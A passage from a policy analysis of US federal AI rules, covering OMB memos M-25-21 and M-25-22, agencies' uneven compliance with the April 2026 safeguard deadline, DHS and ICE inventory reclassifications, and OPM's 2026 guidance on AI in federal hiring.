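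OMB also dropped the rule that agencies should not use AI unless its benefits meaningfully outweigh its risks. OMB had relied on this rule in 2024 when it refused to ban emotion recognition and predictive policing. Agencies are still required to stop using high-impact AI if they cannot properly reduce its risks, and Trump's 2020 order still favors AI whose benefits outweigh its risks. But the new memo has no rule against using a tool that is only slightly useful and somewhat harmful.

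Agencies also got another year to put the safeguards in place.

### The memo on buying AI

The harshest early criticism came from Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers. In *Accelerating AI in the US Government* (2025), she wrote that the new administration had "all but" erased its predecessor's policy, including the testing requirements for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI. But she was comparing the two memos on buying AI, M-24-18 and M-25-22, and did not discuss M-25-21, which contains the main testing duties.

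M-25-22 also has more safeguards than her account suggests. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) requires contracts to ensure compliance with the M-25-21 minimum practices. Agencies must test products before choosing one, as far as practicable, and contracts must let them keep testing afterward. An agency that runs an independent evaluation must use its own data, which should resemble the data the system will handle and be inaccessible to the vendor, so the test is harder to game than a vendor's demonstration.

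Goodman has a stronger case about the requirements the government dropped as a customer. The Biden administration had hoped that agencies could make risk assessments and adversarial testing normal across the industry by demanding them from vendors. According to Goodman, M-24-18 required agencies to follow the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, and to buy generative AI that labels deceptive synthetic content. M-25-22 has neither requirement, and OMB only promises further guidance on generative AI. BSA had asked for a common risk framework and for open standards on labeling AI content, so on these two points the memo disappointed the software industry as well as Goodman, one of the memo's sharpest critics.

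The two new memos also word the definition of high-impact AI differently. When OMB repeated M-25-21's definition in a footnote to M-25-22, it replaced "a principal basis" with "the primary basis," the kind of narrower wording it had avoided in 2024. M-25-22 refers to M-25-21 for the term's meaning, so the broader version should prevail. But a contracting officer who reads only the buying memo could easily apply the narrower test.

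In some ways M-25-22 is strict with vendors. Contracts must permanently bar them from using an agency's non-public data to train commercial AI without the agency's explicit consent. In M-24-10, OMB had only told agencies to consider such terms. Goodman praised the new provisions that make it easier to switch vendors and thought they might help smaller companies win federal contracts.

Law firms mostly told contractors to get ready. PilieroMazza's *OMB Issues Memoranda on Use and Acquisition of AI by Federal Agencies* called M-25-22 "a significant shift" and highlighted its short deadlines. The memo applies to contracts that agencies put out for bids from about the end of September 2025, and to older contracts renewed after that date. A summary in the National Law Review emphasized what agencies still had to do, including offering appeals, publishing waivers and pausing AI that did not comply.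 Brookings pointed out that the rules will apply to vendors only if agencies write them into contracts or the government changes its purchasing regulations.

### The White House's account

The White House described the memos as a break with the past. They "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction from the prior Administration," according to the Benton Institute's *Fact Sheet*, which also repeats the administration's assurance that it was keeping strong protections for privacy and civil rights. In the White House announcement (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes." According to GovCIO's *White House Releases New Memos on AI Acquisition, Innovation*, Parker said the memos would "remove unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions."

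OMB removed a good deal of procedure, but the 2025 memo kept the most demanding parts of M-24-10, such as testing, impact assessments and independent review. The clearest cuts were to the notices and the opt-out, and whether those were unnecessary depends on whether one runs the software or is subject to it. The White House and Goodman both had reasons to emphasize the change, because the administration wanted credit for removing Biden's rules and Goodman wanted to warn people about their loss.

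CDT was more cautious in its first response. It thought the core rules were still in the text but was unsure what agencies would do in practice.

The safeguards in M-24-10 had been due for only four months when OMB replaced them, and compliance was already uneven. Friedler and Selbst found in the 2024 inventories that VA had obtained extensions for almost all of its 145 rights- or safety-impacting uses, though its assessments of the systems already in use without an extension were thorough. VA wrote that its model for predicting veterans' suicide risk was getting less accurate, that clinicians might rely on it too much, and that it could direct care unfairly if it was biased. The Justice Department had 140 such uses and took no extensions. When required to list the key risks of a system in use, it wrote "None" every time, even for facial recognition and other biometric tools and for ShotSpotter,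 a gunshot detector with a well-known false-alarm problem.

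## How agencies have applied the 2025 rules, and the responses

The first dispute over applying M-25-21 was about tax records. In spring 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) made an agreement with the IRS to get data on people it suspected of being in the country illegally. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT told Axios that OMB's protections for AI in immigration were "largely missing" from the agreement. The ACLU's Cody Venzke expected that AI would "probably play a role" in identifying which of the many people with a name like John Smith DHS was looking for. A Treasury spokesperson said the agreement created "a clear and secure process" for helping law enforcement and had a basis in statute.

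The agreement did require anyone using tax information for AI to tell the IRS Office of Safeguards. M-25-21 governs how agencies use AI, not what they write in data-sharing agreements, so the omission doesn't show that either agency broke the rules. To show a violation, critics would need evidence that an agency was relying on untested AI to decide whom to pursue. Venzke said only that he had seen no testing or reporting, and neither DHS nor OMB answered Axios's questions.

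### Homeland Security's inventory

Critics had firmer evidence once DHS published its list of AI uses in January 2026. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 51 active uses that DHS classed as high-impact. DHS listed another 46 uses that OMB presumes are high-impact but that officials had decided were not.

One of the 46 was ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that helps deportation officers extract information from records such as warrants. DHS wrote that ELITE produces only standardized addresses and that these are not a principal basis for any decision. That could be right if officers already have a warrant and only need an address, but it would be much less convincing if they used the addresses to choose whom to arrest. Varoon Mathur, a former AI adviser at OMB, called the classification "jarring."

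DHS classed Mobile Fortify as high-impact. Immigration agents use this app to identify people by comparing their faces or fingerprints with government records. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, had been using it since May 2025, but by January 2026 most of the memo's safeguards were still missing. ICE had not finished an impact assessment or set up monitoring, a fail-safe or a way to appeal. This did not yet break the memo's rules, because agencies had until April to comply.

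DHS missed the April deadline for documenting them and posted its update in July. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the department had by then filled in most of the missing information on safeguards. Tom Bowman of CDT gave DHS credit for the update but found the changes "puzzling and uneven." Several of them deserve a closer look:

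- Customs and Border Protection, another part of DHS, decided that an identity app for travelers was not high-impact after all. It gave no reason and deleted what it had written about the safeguards. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a justification for each such decision, as far as the law allows, so the entry falls short unless DHS published one elsewhere.
- DHS made the same decision about its use of the Consular Consolidated Database, the State Department's store of visa records, but explained why. It described the tool as an advanced search function. Immigration officers use it, with facial recognition, to detect visa fraud.
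- ICE reclassified its license plate reader as a pilot, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025, and deleted its safeguard entries, all of which had read "in-progress." OMB's exemption for pilots covers only a "proposed" use, which is an odd description of a tool that ICE had already been using for months.
- ICE revealed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been running since June 2025. In January it had listed the tool as not yet deployed.
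- ICE retired the "Hurricane Score," which it had used since 2019 to rate from one to five how likely people were to disappear while their immigration cases were pending.

Bowman said that ICE, "intentionally or not," had hidden the translation tool from the public. The dates show that the January entry was wrong, but not why. The deleted entries also don't prove that the agencies stopped applying safeguards. The retirement of the Hurricane Score might show that the duty to stop using a tool is working as OMB intended, but Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings could only guess that the score was retired because it hadn't helped.

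In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) concluded in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's own minimal standards. The record supports them on the missed deadline and the unexplained change to the travelers' app.

### The April 2026 deadline elsewhere

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the deadline of April 3, 2026. The answers and inventories it described in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* varied widely:

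| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the safeguard fields for all 90 high-impact uses in operation; retired four others or moved them back to development |
| Labor | Reported one high-impact use and said it had paused or stopped anything non-compliant |
| NASA | Reported one high-impact use, with monitoring unfinished and no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
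| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use as not high-impact; had not met all the requirements for the one in operation |
| Energy | Reclassified both high-impact uses in operation, which were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Had not posted an updated inventory |

A NASA spokesperson said the agency had the proper guardrails in place, but its own AI inventory contradicts this. DHS had a stronger justification than most agencies because a partial shutdown had limited its work for more than 50 days. Darrell West of Brookings didn't accept that justification, because "people knew this deadline was coming up." Anex-Ries added that agencies had been working on similar safeguards since March 2024.

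In the Justice Department's 2025 AI inventory, none of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a finished impact assessment, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*. The department said the work was under way. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained in FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* that the inventory's descriptions were too vague to show who was auditing or testing the systems.

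Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives the broadest figures. Agencies listed 445 high-impact uses in 2025, compared with 351 rights- or safety-impacting uses the year before, but these fell from 16.5 to 12.3 percent of all uses. More than 85 percent of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. This figure doesn't show how many systems broke the rules in April, because agencies had begun publishing the inventories in January, and a blank field can mean either that an agency skipped a safeguard or that it applied the safeguard without recording it.

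VA's entries show that a filled-in field may not tell the public much. Friedler had praised the department's detailed risk assessments in the 2024 inventory. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, she said that much of that detail was gone. She said VA might still be taking the same care without publishing the details, but she had "a lot less confidence" that it was.

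### Few waivers, many reclassifications

In 2023 the civil liberties groups worried that agencies would use waivers to escape the safeguards. So far there is little sign that they have. FedScoop found that most agencies didn't mention waivers, and its one example was the Energy Department excusing a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The department had also classed the tool as not high-impact, and tools in that class don't need a waiver.

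Agencies may have issued more waivers than they have reported. M-25-21 requires each agency either to publish a summary of its waivers or to state that it has none, so an agency that publishes nothing has not met the requirement. There also appears to be no government-wide count of systems that agencies shut down because of the deadline. About 9 percent of the uses in the 2025 inventory were retired, but agencies retire software for many reasons. OMB had approved five extensions for DHS under the old memo, FedScoop reported, but M-25-21 does not provide for them.

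Agencies need waivers much less if they can decide that a use isn't high-impact. In the 2025 inventories, they decided this for 110 uses that OMB presumes are high-impact. Brookings also matched uses across the two years by name and found that 175 of those in the old protected categories, or 85 percent, were still high-impact. Agencies had downgraded the other 32, including nine that the Justice Department uses for law enforcement, such as tools for sorting threats reported to the FBI. They had upgraded eight other uses.

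The 85 percent figure is good evidence that agencies did not use the new memo to abandon the safeguards wholesale. Some downgrades were sensible, such as the Energy Department's downgrade of an office assistant, which few people would expect to need an impact assessment. But in more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision, in Brookings' words. OMB's test is whether it is "*a* principal basis." If the agencies themselves used "the" instead of "a," they were applying a narrower test than the memo's.

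Wirtschafter thinks even the correct wording is too narrow. Friedler told FedScoop that it confuses some officials and gives others a loophole, because most high-impact systems inform a human who then decides. She would prefer to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which is easier to answer. That test would also bring back the problem of the Postal Service's digit reader. The current phrase dates from M-24-10, but since 2025 a lower-ranking official has been able to rely on it to exempt a listed use.

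### Does flexibility make agencies inconsistent?

In *Who Governs Government AI?*, written for the Federation of American Scientists a few weeks before the deadline, Langevin (2026) predicted uneven results. Langevin accepted that agencies face different risks and should assess them differently, but objected to letting each agency also design its own procedures, because protection would then depend on each agency's staff and expertise, and the agencies with the least of both may serve the people with the most to lose.

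Langevin compared four agencies' plans. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, had a safety team to review possible high-impact uses and a board to consider waivers. The Labor Department had a standard assessment form. DHS had its own framework for identifying risky systems. The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, a small body that supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, D.C., was still working out its procedures. FedScoop also found that some agencies had more elaborate steps than others for identifying high-impact AI.

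Staffing is a constraint. Langevin noted that 317,000 federal workers left the government in 2025, and that many AI specialists hired under Biden were still on probation and easy to dismiss. But staffing only partly explains the events of April. DHS, which Langevin had named among the better-equipped agencies, missed the deadline by months, and the Justice Department appears to have done the same. The General Services Administration, despite its procedures, published an inventory that didn't sort uses by risk. Resources evidently aren't enough if an agency's leaders have other priorities.

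It is also unclear how much of the inconsistency comes from M-25-21. Well before either memo, a 2023 study cited by Langevin found that nearly half of agencies had failed to publish required inventories. EPIC's *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans* reviewed 31 agencies' plans under the earlier rules and called most of their content vague and detached from real uses. OMB also kept the 2024 test for waivers, so Langevin was wrong that the new memo's test is more permissive.

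CDT (2026) reached a conclusion similar to Langevin's, describing M-25-21's first year as "progress on paper, but gaps in practice." It blamed shrinking resources, unclear requirements and "ideological pressures." One possible source of such pressure is M-26-04, a December 2025 OMB memo that, according to ExecutiveGov, requires agencies to buy AI that follows "unbiased AI" principles. But CDT's summary doesn't name that memo, and the groups' reactions to it rarely come up in the debate over M-25-21.

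In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed OMB's guidance rather than agencies' compliance. GAO asked 12 experts what makes it hard to protect privacy when using AI, and identified ten problems that OMB could reasonably address. OMB had fully addressed two of them, the need for skilled staff and the need to expand AI use with privacy protections in place. GAO recommended that OMB specify the known privacy risks and help agencies share solutions. OMB did not comment on the draft.

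### AI in federal hiring

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised agencies that AI used in hiring is "generally not" high-impact, even when it screens résumés or recommends candidates. OPM wanted to speed up hiring, which takes 87 days on average, and its *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* said that agencies had been "overly cautious."

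In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), OPM argues that whether AI is a principal basis for a decision depends on who supplies the reasons for it. For example, software might summarize an applicant's résumé and recommend rejection. If an official then reads the whole file, reaches an independent conclusion and records the evidence for it, OPM says the official's review justifies the decision and the AI is not a principal basis. If the official just approves the recommendation, the AI is a principal basis and the safeguards apply.

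This reading has some support in M-25-21, where OMB says AI can be part of a high-impact process without being high-impact itself. OPM also acknowledges that "pre-employment screening" and "hiring" are on OMB's list of presumed uses, and that an agency must document the facts before setting the presumption aside. OPM consulted OMB but says its views are not official OMB determinations and that M-25-21 prevails in any conflict.

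But OPM is no longer asking whether the software's recommendation was a principal basis for the decision. A decision can have more than one, so an official's good reasons for rejecting someone don't rule out the recommendation as another. People who have just read a recommendation may also look for evidence that agrees with it. OPM tries to deal with this by requiring that the official would have reached the same result from the original documents, but verifying that requires someone to review the file afresh.

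OPM's position is strongest on drafting job advertisements and analyzing past hiring, where the AI doesn't assess any current applicant, and weakest on ranking applicants. For example, when software scores 400 applicants and the top 20 go to a manager, OPM would usually not call this high-impact if an official can trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's answers, and certifies the results. That may be reasonable if the software only adds up points for licenses and years of experience. But if it rates how well an essay demonstrates leadership, its score is the main reason the other 380 applicants don't reach the manager.

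Software can save officials some time by finding the relevant page in a file, but the more thoroughly they review every application, as OPM's conditions require, the less time they save. An agency under pressure to hire faster will be tempted to skimp on the review, which by OPM's account would make the use high-impact.

ICE had been more cautious than OPM now recommends. In January it classed as high-impact a tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to score résumés, though it started using the tool before finishing the tests. It had retired the tool by July.

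Anex-Ries told FedScoop that the guidance was broadly a positive step because it gave agencies clear instructions (*OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, 2026). His main worry was that software could have "a pretty big bearing on an employment decision" and still not be covered by the safeguards. Other rules would continue to apply, including those on veterans' preference, disability accommodation and the job-relatedness of selection methods.

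OPM's approach assumes that agencies have enough staff to do the reviews. In October 2026 an IT official at the Agriculture Department said that cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). A hiring office in that position could not meet OPM's conditions and would have to apply the safeguards or get a waiver.
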